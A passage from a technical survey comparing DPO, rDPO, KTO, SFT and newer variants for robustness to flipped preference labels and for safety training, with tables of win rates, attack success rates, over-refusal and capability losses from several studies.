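rDPO beats DPO on all three measures, but its lead over cDPO is small. On AlpacaFarm with LLaMA2-7B, the gap of 0.12 is less than the variation between runs. On safety it is a single percentage point. cDPO again does better than DPO, as on Golden HH, although its average push is worse.

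Zhu and colleagues also varied the flip rate on HH. DPO's share of safe responses fell steadily, from 45% at 20% flips to 42% at 30% and 38% at 40%, unlike ranking accuracy on Golden HH, which collapsed. The main results don't include the starting model or DPO trained on unflipped labels, so they don't show how much of the unsafe behavior the flips caused. Even with the best method, more than four in ten responses were unsafe.

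PORT, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and reduces the weight of token positions where the rejected response's token ranks unusually high compared with the chosen one's. Its safety advantage over DPO grew from 11 points with 20% of labels flipped to 15 points with 40% flipped.

### Newer methods and a doubtful baseline

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to correct suspicious labels rather than only reduce their influence. Its method, Posterior Label Correction, compares each pair's margin with a running average to estimate whether the label is correct, the label is flipped or the pair is a tie. It then mixes the DPO loss, the reversed loss and a third loss that discourages large margins.

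Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one pass over UltraFeedback with between 5% and 30% of the labels flipped. A reward model compared the trained model's responses to 80 test questions with those from a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the model did as well as DPO without added flips.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
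| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With only 80 questions, each win rate has a sampling error of about five points. The scores for "rDPO" with 20% and 30% of labels flipped are still too low to be due to chance. They don't show that rDPO does worse than DPO on the same noisy data, because the model it was compared against was trained on unflipped labels.

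A second experiment makes that comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B and two other preference datasets. It compared each model with one trained by DPO on the same flipped labels. On Nectar, "rDPO" won 44.4% of comparisons at 20% flips and 48.1% at 30%. On ORPO-mix, it won 40.2% and 41.5%, so it did worse than DPO all four times. PLC-DPO won 72.3% and 69.5% on the two datasets at 30% flips.

This baseline may not be rDPO. In their list of baselines, Cho and colleagues attribute it to a 2024 paper by Park and others on separating length from quality, which is the source of the length correction usually called R-DPO. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues elsewhere and don't report a value for ε. If the baseline corrects for length, its failure under flipped labels is unsurprising and isn't evidence about rDPO. If it is the robust loss with a fixed ε, the value may have been wrong for most of the flip rates.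 These results shouldn't count against rDPO until someone identifies which loss was used.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) adds a penalty on individual tokens in the rejected response that the policy model has made unusually probable. Ji and Wan flipped 20% of the labels and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. DPO's win rate fell by 8.7% and their method's by 2.9%, but they don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. DPO's win rate with clean labels was 62.8%, so it fell to 54.1% if the drop is in percentage points, or 57.3% if it is relative. The experiment didn't include cDPO, rDPO or KTO.

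*ROPO* describes a method that alternates between training with a loss that reduces the weight of contradictory labels and removing the pairs with the highest losses. The paper reports that the method's win rate fell by no more than 4% with 40% of labels flipped, in tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In Cho and colleagues' comparisons against DPO on the same data, ROPO won 69.3% on Nectar with 30% of labels flipped but only 25.9% with none flipped. A method that does well on noisy labels can therefore be a poor choice for clean ones, and developers usually don't know whether a dataset's labels are noisy.

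### The missing test of KTO

None of these experiments trains KTO on flipped labels. Cho and colleagues train a version of KTO on split pairs, but only with the original labels. The case for KTO's robustness to noise therefore rests mainly on the arguments about its loss. The closest experiment is Nishimori and colleagues' test of SymPO, which applies a similar symmetric loss to pairs.

For a direct test, a researcher would have to choose whether to flip labels before or after splitting the pairs into separate examples for KTO. If the researcher flips 20% of the pairs and then splits them, both labels from each flipped pair are wrong. If the researcher splits the pairs first and flips each binary label independently with 20% probability, 64% of the original pairs end up with two correct labels, 32% with one and 4% with none. Both designs make 20% of KTO's labels wrong, but only the first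 lets DPO and rDPO train on the same mistakes as KTO. The second is closer to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data KTO was designed for.

The results would also depend on when they are measured, because KTO gives less weight to a wrong label only once the model has learned to contradict it. An experiment could test this by tracking the implicit rewards of mislabeled responses throughout training, with each method at its own best learning rate.

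The flip experiments also largely omit SFT. The best direct evidence about SFT comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who fine-tuned on wrong answers, using correct and incorrect targets instead of flipped preferences.

### What artificial flips leave out

In most of these experiments, every pair has the same chance of being flipped. At rates below 50%, most labels on each topic therefore remain correct, as rDPO and KTO require. Real labeling mistakes can cluster by topic, so on some topics most labels may be wrong.

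Some tests make close pairs more likely to be flipped, which is more realistic. Im and Li found similar trends with this kind of noise. Zhu and colleagues compared it with uniform flips on HH at a 40% noise level, and the noise-tolerant methods lost some of their advantage over DPO. PORT fell from 53% safe responses with uniform flips to 49%, and Dr. DPO fell from 48% to 44%, while DPO produced 38% in both cases.

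One reason may be that wrong labels on close pairs are harder to detect. *ROPO* gives an example in which 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people prefer the better response in each pair. In this example, DPO's loss reliably separates correct labels from flipped ones only if the model's preference probabilities are within four percentage points of their best values. A model partway through training is unlikely to be that accurate.

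Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics show the same difficulty. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, a flipped pair received a higher "flip" score than an unaltered one about 73% of the time. When they instead flipped what they call hard pairs, the figure was 49% with 20% of labels flipped, no better than chance, and 29% with 5% flipped, meaning that the unaltered pair usually received the higher score.

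Flipping labels is also a poor way to simulate ties. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with ties, meaning pairs of responses with equal scores, placed in random order. Neither order is wrong, so there is no correct label to restore. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 points without added ties to 18.5 points at 30%, which suggests that ties can do real harm even when no label is reversed.

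The stated flip rate may also differ from the true share of wrong labels, because Anthropic HH already contains mistakes. If 10% of its labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would correct some of those mistakes and leave 34% of the labels wrong. An rDPO baseline with ε set to 0.3 would then correct for too little noise. On a cleaner dataset, the researcher knows the rate exactly and can set ε to match it, but a developer wouldn't have that information.

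Experiments usually also keep flipped labels out of the earlier stages of training. Zhu and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models, and Cho and colleagues start from models fine-tuned on a separate dialogue dataset, so the flips affect only preference training and not the reference model.

Finally, PKU-SafeRLHF has many pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and swapping two responses can't create such pairs. A more realistic test for safety training would keep some of these pairs, reverse 40% of the labels on profanity and 2% of the labels on weapons, and then measure the attack success rate separately for each topic.

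## Experiments with paired and unpaired data

KTO's main practical advantage is that it can learn from unpaired responses. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by removing the pairing from ordinary preference data in stages. They measured general quality rather than safety. In other experiments that measured safety, the dataset's content often matters more than its format.

### Taking pairs apart

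The mildest change is to split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, keeping all the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion. The data combined Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant (the OASST1 dialogues) and SHP, a set of ranked Reddit answers. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with preferred responses from the data. It judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so there is no separate safety score.

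After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on Pythia. This may be partly because models trained with DPO but without SFT gave much longer responses and tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. All methods used DPO's default learning rate, which is lower than the paper recommends for KTO, so the setup didn't favor KTO.

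Splitting the pairs still leaves both responses to each prompt in the data, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on only one response per prompt.

| Model, data and measure | DPO on pairs | KTO on all responses | KTO on one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β-SFT, UltraFeedback, GSM8K | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr-β-SFT, UltraFeedback, BIG-Bench Hard | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
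| Mistral-7B, OpenAssistant, win rate | 60.0% | 65.2% | 63.1% |

This halved the UltraFeedback data and cut the OpenAssistant data by 72%, because OpenAssistant has several responses to many prompts. KTO still scored higher than DPO in all three rows. But on OpenAssistant its lead was 3.1 points, which could be chance, because each win rate has a 90% confidence interval of almost four points either way. The UltraFeedback leads are larger, but the DPO run there was weak. It barely changed the model's GSM8K score, which was 39.0 before any preference training, and lowered its BIG-Bench Hard score, which was 46.3.

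In the third test, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B and kept all the undesirable ones. At the 90% level, they raised the weight λ_D to 13.33, which gave the remaining desirable examples slightly more total weight than the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO.

These tests show that KTO can learn without a second response, but they don't reproduce real binary feedback. A response was still labelled desirable because it had beaten another one. Random discarding also leaves good and bad examples spread over the same kinds of prompt, whereas real users might give thumbs-down mostly to coding answers and thumbs-up mostly to casual chat. Jung and colleagues consider it implausible that the two kinds of feedback come from the same distribution, and their method, BCO, includes a correction for the difference. They report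 that BCO did best on three datasets of real binary feedback, with two base models.

Results from one dataset may also not hold on another. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split pairs into single examples and compared KTO with a version whose reference point stays at zero. Which loss did clearly better depended on the dataset.

### What unpaired harmless prompts add

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest safety result in KTO's favor. They fine-tuned SEA-Lion, a Llama 3 8B variant for Southeast Asian languages, to reduce toxic responses in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Each unsafe prompt had a pair of responses, a refusal written by GPT-4o and the model's original response. Each harmless prompt had only one response, an ordinary answer. SFT and KTO could use the harmless prompts, while DPO trained only on the pairs.

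| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on the pairs only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on all the data | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| DPO without SFT | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO without SFT | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |

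The fourth row separates the effect of the loss from that of the data by training KTO on the same pairs as DPO. KTO then refused even more harmless prompts than DPO. The harmless examples brought over-refusal down from 30.6% to 1.0%. If every prompt in the preference data calls for a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing everything, whichever loss it trains with.

A developer could give DPO the same information by turning each harmless prompt into a pair, with the ordinary answer as the chosen response and a stock refusal as the rejected one. Lim and colleagues didn't try this, so their result is a good argument for including harmless prompts, and KTO's advantage is that it can use them without pairing. SFT doesn't need pairs either, and it came within about a percentage point of the best KTO model on all three measures.

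The last row complicates Ethayarajh and colleagues' claim that sufficiently large or capable models can skip SFT before KTO. Without SFT, the KTO model refused far fewer unsafe prompts, although it also gave the fewest toxic responses. Lim and colleagues saw a sudden jump in KL divergence during this run while the rewards on unsafe examples declined. Running SFT first prevented the jump, which they suspect led KTO to give too much priority to the desirable examples.

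In a different safety experiment, KTO did badly when used for harmlessness training. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Using DPO for both steps worked well, and so did KTO followed by DPO. But DPO followed by KTO was significantly worse than DPO for both steps in GPT-4 evaluations. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training and leave the reasons to future work.

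The Singlish results are evidence against such a general conclusion. A narrower explanation is possible if the binary labels came from splitting PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness pairs, because that would have marked many unsafe responses as desirable.

### When both responses are unsafe

Take the earlier pair in which both responses give hacking advice and the annotators ranked one as less harmful. Let g⁺ and g⁻ again be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training, with equal KTO weights, the three possible treatments of this pair move the model in these directions:

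DPO: g⁺ − g⁻

KTO with both responses marked undesirable: −g⁺ − g⁻

KTO on the split pair: g⁺ − g⁻

DPO raises the probability of the less harmful response relative to the other, while KTO with the annotators' safety labels lowers the probability of both. If the developer instead labels the chosen response as desirable, KTO's first update points in exactly the same direction as DPO's, so KTO loses its advantage over DPO.

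As a toy example, suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt: a refusal (20% probability), milder hacking advice (40%) and more severe hacking advice (40%). A DPO update raises the score (logit) of the milder advice by 1, lowers that of the more severe advice by 1, and leaves the refusal's score unchanged. The probability of the milder advice rises to 76%, while the more severe advice falls to 10% and the refusal to 14%. The model now gives unsafe advice 86% of the time, up from 80%, even though it has correctly learned to prefer the milder advice to the more severe advice.

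When both unsafe responses are labelled undesirable, KTO lowers their scores equally and raises the refusal's score by twice as much. Score changes of −0.5, −0.5 and +1 bring the refusal to 53% and each piece of advice to about 24%. Similarity between the two unsafe responses also helps, because lowering one tends to lower the other. In DPO, similarity between the two responses can lower the chosen one.

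The toy model makes KTO look better because the probability lost by the undesirable responses can only move to the refusal. A real model could shift it to a third way of hacking the database. Labeling both responses undesirable gives no example of a good response and discards the annotators' judgment that one was worse. A direct test would be to train KTO twice on the same PKU-SafeRLHF responses, once with the safety marks and once with labels from split pairs. Neither Lim and colleagues nor Wachi and colleagues made that comparison.

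### Removing pairs with the same safety mark

With DPO, a developer can instead leave such pairs out. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with just over 30,000 pairs. They marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. Their model was Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the effect of adding each step to the ones before it. The scores come from the Safe RLHF project's evaluation models, and a helpfulness score of zero equals the level of that project's own trained model.

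| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| With SFT on the safe responses first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Without pairs of two safe responses either | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Removing the unsafe pairs improved both safety and helpfulness, so they were only harmful in this experiment. Removing the safe pairs then improved safety more, by 15 points compared with 9, but lowered helpfulness by more than the previous step had raised it. Only the safe pairs had labels showing which response was more helpful. The remaining pairs contrasted safe responses with unsafe ones, and a model can satisfy that contrast with a curt refusal.

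Likelihood displacement could also explain part of the safety gain. Two safe responses to a harmful request are often similar refusals, and Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs with DPO can make models refuse less. Xu and colleagues didn't measure likelihood displacement or run a control that removed the same number of pairs at random.

They describe the filtering as eliminating "noise or controversies", but a removed pair may be labeled correctly, so rDPO's correction for flipped labels cannot replace the filter.

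### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use safety marks to decide what to do with each pair. They start from the requirement that a model should never give an unsafe response, which amounts to giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The formula for the best model under the RLHF objective then gives such responses a probability of zero. Under this reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. This leads to three rules for pairs ranked by helpfulness:

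- If the chosen response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

SafeDPO also adds a setting Δ to the DPO loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

L = −log σ(m − Δ)

Pairs of two safe responses keep the ordinary loss. For a mixed pair with margin m, the weight becomes σ(Δ − m) instead of σ(−m). The main experiments set Δ to 10, which gives a pair with a margin of 4 a weight of 0.998, compared with 0.018 under DPO. The model therefore keeps learning to separate safe from unsafe responses long after DPO would nearly stop. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change which model is best in theory, but it does change training. Helpfulness fell when Δ was 50, and they note that a very large Δ resembles unlikelihood training, the unweighted method that can make a model degenerate.

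The experiments trained Alpaca-7B, after SFT, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared SafeDPO with ordinary DPO on three versions of the data. The helpfulness scores in the table come from an evaluation model and are scaled so that SFT is 0 and DPO on the helpfulness ranking is 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous.

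| Training data | Safe responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safe responses, unsafe XSTest prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness ranking | 38.6% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, same ranking without unsafe chosen responses | 50.5% | 9.0 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness ranking | 76.8% | 1.0 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 | 100% | 12.4% |

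Kim and colleagues conclude from the second row that filtering isn't enough, but the filter is crude. It discards pairs in which the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, although a safety method needs exactly that contrast. SafeDPO keeps these pairs and swaps their order so that the safe response is preferred.

Xu and colleagues had already used nearly the same data without the margin. They removed the pairs of two unsafe responses, and their labeling rule then produces the same pairs as SafeDPO's three rules. They got 80.8% safe responses, but with a different starting model and evaluator, so the gap between that figure and SafeDPO's 97.2% doesn't measure the effect of Δ. Kim and colleagues tested the margin more directly by adding a Δ of 10 to DPO on the harmlessness ranking, which raised safe responses from 76.8% to 93.9% and helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. Most of SafeDPO's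 lead over this baseline therefore disappears when both have the margin. They also report that SafeDPO was already very safe without it, which suggests that either the relabeling or the margin alone can produce much of the improvement in safety.

SafeDPO improved safety but refused harmless prompts about three times as often as DPO trained on the harmlessness ranking. GPT-4 judged all of SafeDPO's test responses safe, while five human annotators gave it slightly lower safety ratings. On 100 questions with two responses each, they marked 94.3% of its responses as safe and 49.9% as helpful, compared with 43% and 86.8% for the SFT model. The annotators were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so competent help with a crime counted in the SFT model's favor.

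SafeDPO depends heavily on accurate safety labels. If an annotator wrongly labels one of two safe responses as unsafe, the rules rank the other one first, even if it is less helpful. Δ then gives this mistake almost the maximum weight until the margin approaches 10. Estimates from BeaverTails suggest that about 10% of safety labels could be wrong. The experiments didn't vary the share of wrong labels.

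### One harmful response per prompt

A dataset can also contain harmful responses with no safe counterpart, which rules out DPO and SafeDPO. In December 2024, Lu and colleagues therefore chose KTO as a baseline for their semantic loss, which pushes a model's predictions away from unsafe text. They marked 1,000 harmful responses to toxic prompts as undesirable and 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples as desirable. They tuned KTO's weights as its designers advise. At this 20-to-1 ratio, the recommended range gives each harmful response 13 to 20 times the weight of an ordinary example.

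Llama 7B was much less safe after KTO than after training with the semantic loss, and the other three models showed similar results. KTO also led to worse answers. On AlpacaEval, judges preferred Llama 7B's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 35.5% of the time after KTO, 56.1% after SFT on the ordinary examples and 57.4% after training with the semantic loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 61.5%, 72.1% and 73.4%.

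Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model. They started from pretrained models without SFT, which give poor responses, so KTO only had to improve on those. KTO's gradient makes this explanation plausible. KTO nearly stops learning from an ordinary good answer once that answer is far more probable than it was under the reference model, even though its absolute probability can still be low. The SFT loss, which the semantic method keeps for ordinary examples, continues to raise that probability.

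The comparison therefore tests KTO without SFT as much as KTO on unpaired data. A fairer baseline would have applied KTO after SFT on the Alpaca examples. The data are also an extreme case of the mismatch that Jung and colleagues describe. All the undesirable responses answer toxic prompts and all the desirable ones answer ordinary prompts, so the dataset contains no examples of a good response to a toxic prompt.

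That gap alone doesn't prevent success, since the semantic loss worked with the same kind of data. After training with that loss on only 100 harmful examples, Llama 7B gave 5 harmful responses to 518 toxic test prompts, compared with 80 after SFT on safe responses to 100 toxic prompts. A few unsafe responses can thus be more useful for training than the same number of safe ones, if the loss uses them well.

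### Collection costs

Lu and colleagues' harmful responses were also easy to collect. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions, had it answer toxic prompts, and used OpenAI's moderation service to pick out the harmful answers, so nobody had to write or compare responses. Safe responses for SFT are usually harder to collect because an unsafe model can't reliably produce them, so a person or a safer model has to. A preference pair also requires a second response and a judgment of which is better.

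Qin and colleagues included the full cost of making pairs in their estimate for KTO because they made pairs first. A company that already collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users pays almost nothing extra for KTO's labels, but has less control over which prompts they cover. Computing costs may offset some of the saving, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that estimating KTO's reference point could make training take up to 60% longer than fixing it at zero.

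Cheap text generation weakens the case for unpaired data. If a model can write a refusal to any harmful prompt for a fraction of a cent, a developer can fill in the missing half of a pair, as Lim and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But the completed pairs may suit DPO poorly if the new responses differ from what the model being trained would write. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak first row of their results to this kind of mismatch, and SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised the safety rate by 16.4 points.

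### What conversion loses

Each conversion between formats requires an assumption or some new data.

| Conversion | What the developer has to assume or add |
|---|---|
| Pair to response to copy | The chosen response is good enough to imitate |
| Pair to binary labels | The chosen response is acceptable and the rejected one is not |
| Binary labels to pair | Another response to the same prompt, with the opposite label |
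| Response to copy to pair | A worse response to the same prompt |

The assumption in the second row can fail because the chosen response may be unsafe, as in the hacking example, or because the rejected response may be safe and of good quality. Lu and colleagues did not take their harmful examples from existing preference datasets for the second reason. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own use of this assumption naive and expect a more careful conversion to improve KTO.

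Converting safety marks to pairs also loses data, because two marks produce a ranking only when they differ. If 55% of responses are unsafe, as in BeaverTails, and the two responses to a prompt are independent, 49.5% of pairs have one safe and one unsafe response, 30% have two unsafe responses and 20% have two safe ones. Real responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the usable share is probably smaller. The marks also can't show which of two safe answers is more helpful, and removing that information reduced helpfulness in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

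A developer can subtract numerical ratings to get a ranking or apply a threshold to get binary labels, but *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) suggests that the results depend on whether annotators see the responses separately or together. In one test, annotators rated responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or side by side. When the researchers turned both sets of ratings into rankings, the rankings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these inconsistencies may be ties rather than reversals, but the paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together.

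Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that are already binary, especially when one label is much more common than the other. For paired data, they expect DPO to do better when the preferences are consistent and have little noise, and KTO to do better when they are noisy or contradictory. In safety data, the choice also depends on whether each response has its own safety label. If so, a developer using DPO can drop pairs or reverse their rankings. A developer using KTO can label both responses in a pair undesirable, even though the ranking alone would have made one of them desirable.

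## Safety benchmarks that compare the methods side by side

Most direct comparisons of the four methods on safety come from researchers proposing a new method. They train models with their own method and several baselines on the same prompts, then count harmful responses. Qin and colleagues compared all four methods this way, as did *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) left out KTO, and Lim and colleagues left out rDPO in their Singlish experiment.

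| Study | Starting models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Safe and unsafe responses by GPT-4o to prompts in four languages |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 700 pairs, made from 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages |
| Yang and colleagues | Four pretrained models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a smaller version of PKU-SafeRLHF |
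| Lim and colleagues | One chat model with 8 billion parameters | 25,000 Singlish examples, half of them harmless |

### Attack success in ten languages

Qin and colleagues took their training prompts, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, from XSafety, a multilingual set of safety questions. They tested the models in these four languages and six others. The tests were MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each language, and a set of 500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, translated by GPT-4o. The table gives attack success rates for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The columns without Swahili average the published rates for the other nine languages.

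| Training | MultiJail | MultiJail without Swahili | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF without Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 10.3% |
| SFT | 8.5% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 3.5% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| rDPO | 6.1% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| KTO | 7.0% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |

All four methods made the model much safer. rDPO's lead on MultiJail comes entirely from Swahili, where its rate was 29.5% (lower is safer), compared with 43.8% for KTO, 50.8% for SFT and 53.3% for DPO. In the other nine languages, rDPO does no better than DPO on MultiJail and has the highest rate of the four on PKU-SafeRLHF.

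On Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the methods rank in a different order and the gaps between them are small. SFT does best of the four on MultiJail but worst on PKU-SafeRLHF. The MultiJail rate falls from 21.7% to 17.1% with SFT, 18.7% with KTO, 19.5% with DPO and 19.7% with rDPO. The PKU-SafeRLHF rate falls from 22.1% to 18.0% with KTO, 18.7% with rDPO, 18.9% with DPO and 19.0% with SFT.

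Swahili distorts these averages too, since all four Qwen models fail on about 95% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. Many of those failures are probably gibberish, because the judge, GPT-4o, labels nonsensical or irrelevant responses "invalid", and these count as failures. Qin and colleagues give a breakdown only for their own method. One version of it failed on 63.8% of the Swahili prompts, giving unsafe responses to 6.7% and invalid responses to 57.1%. In their example from the DPO model, the response repeats a few Swahili words over and over. They report that invalid responses are negligible except when the Qwen models respond to Swahili prompts.

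KTO has the lowest rate of the four methods in six of the eight comparisons (four models on two tests), always by less than a percentage point. SFT is the least predictable. It made LLaMA-2-7B-Chat less safe overall, raising its MultiJail rate from 22.0% to 26.0%. The model became safer in English and Chinese, but its rate rose from 51% to 96% in Thai and from 32% to 95% in Swahili, neither of which was in the training data.

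### What clean pairs leave untested

Qin and colleagues added no label noise, and GPT-4o generated their preference pairs to specification, so the right ε for rDPO is close to zero. Any real difference between DPO and rDPO must come from rDPO's noise correction, which the data didn't need, or from different learning rates and batch sizes.

They don't state which ε they used. They trained with TRL, where ε defaults to zero, and that default would make the rDPO baseline a second DPO run. The two methods' scores are nearly equal on Qwen-3-8B but far apart on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so the results don't show whether ε was left at zero.

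KTO's ability to learn from unpaired responses also went unused, since KTO received both responses to every prompt. With only one response per prompt, its data would have cost about as much as SFT's rather than DPO's. The comparison therefore tests KTO's loss function on balanced, accurate labels, where KTO did slightly better than DPO.

Zhao and colleagues' data contain noise from machine translation. They had each model write refusals to 100 English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, paired each refusal with the dataset's rejected response, and used Google Translate for the other languages. They argue that preference methods work poorly with such translations. When they repeated the training with three translation models of different quality, the baselines' safety varied considerably. But poor translation seldom reverses a label, because a badly translated refusal is still safer than a badly translated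 harmful response. Their data therefore contain few of the reversed labels that rDPO corrects for.

Only one of the four studies, by Yang and colleagues, includes deliberate label flips. The flips lowered DPO's win rate more than the win rates of the noise-tolerant variants. Only Lim and colleagues gave KTO unpaired data.

### Safety against general ability

Qin and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages, and mathematics with MGSM, a set of school problems in 11 languages.

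| Training | LLaMA-3, MMMLU | LLaMA-3, MGSM | Qwen-3, MMMLU | Qwen-3, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| SFT | 17.7 | 20.8 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 53.1 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| rDPO | 22.9 | 51.9 | 65.3 | 65.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 65.9 |

On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the safety gains came with large losses in general knowledge scores: about 7 points for DPO, 14 for KTO, 25 for rDPO and 31 for SFT. Qin and colleagues' own method improved safety without these losses. It trains the model to match the responses it gives when it also sees the prompt in English, with instructions to reason in English. This reduced the MultiJail rate to 2.0% and left the MMMLU score at 48.2.

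The lower scores can't be due to lost knowledge alone. Each MMMLU question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25. SFT and rDPO scored less than that on average, and rDPO scored 3.2 in Swahili and 1.3 in Yoruba. Scores this low suggest that the models often failed to give an answer the scoring program could use, perhaps because they refused or replied in the wrong format. SFT on safety responses can't have taught Qwen-3 arithmetic, but it raised the model's score on English math problems from 51.6 to 92.8, which also points to a problem with answer format.

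The LLaMA-3 results in Swahili suggest that some of the measured safety may have the same cause as the lost ability.

| Training | Swahili attack success, MultiJail | Swahili MMMLU | Swahili MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 36.4 | 30.4 |
| DPO | 53.3% | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| SFT | 50.8% | 13.7 | 4.0 |
| KTO | 43.8% | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| rDPO | 29.5% | 3.2 | 30.4 |

The lower a method's attack success rate in Swahili, the lower its score on MMMLU, a test of general knowledge. A greater tendency to refuse Swahili questions of any kind could explain this pattern. But rDPO solved as many Swahili math problems as the untrained model, so it can't have been refusing everything. Reading a sample of the MMMLU answers marked wrong would show whether they were refusals.

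The same methods don't always cause the same loss of ability either. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model, with all four. Its score on a seven-language version of the same exam was 48.5 before training and between 47.7 and 48.2 afterwards. They used far fewer training pairs and lower learning rates. They also got smaller safety gains from SFT and KTO, so it would be more useful to compare the methods' safety gains at the same loss of ability.

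### How the ranking changes between studies

The table shows results from three studies. The first four rows use MultiJail. The last two use held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and score responses with MD-Judge, a language model trained to classify them as safe or unsafe.

| Study and model | None | SFT | DPO | rDPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 21.2% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
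| Zhao and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 22.3% | 14.7% | 33.3% | 18.6% |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 67.5% | 69.9% | 26.6% | 6.6% | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 70.6% | 20.6% | 4.5% | Not tested |

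rDPO is the best of the tested baselines in the first row and worse than no training at all in the second. In the last two rows it cuts DPO's failure rate by three quarters or more. No general statement about rDPO's safety fits all of these results.

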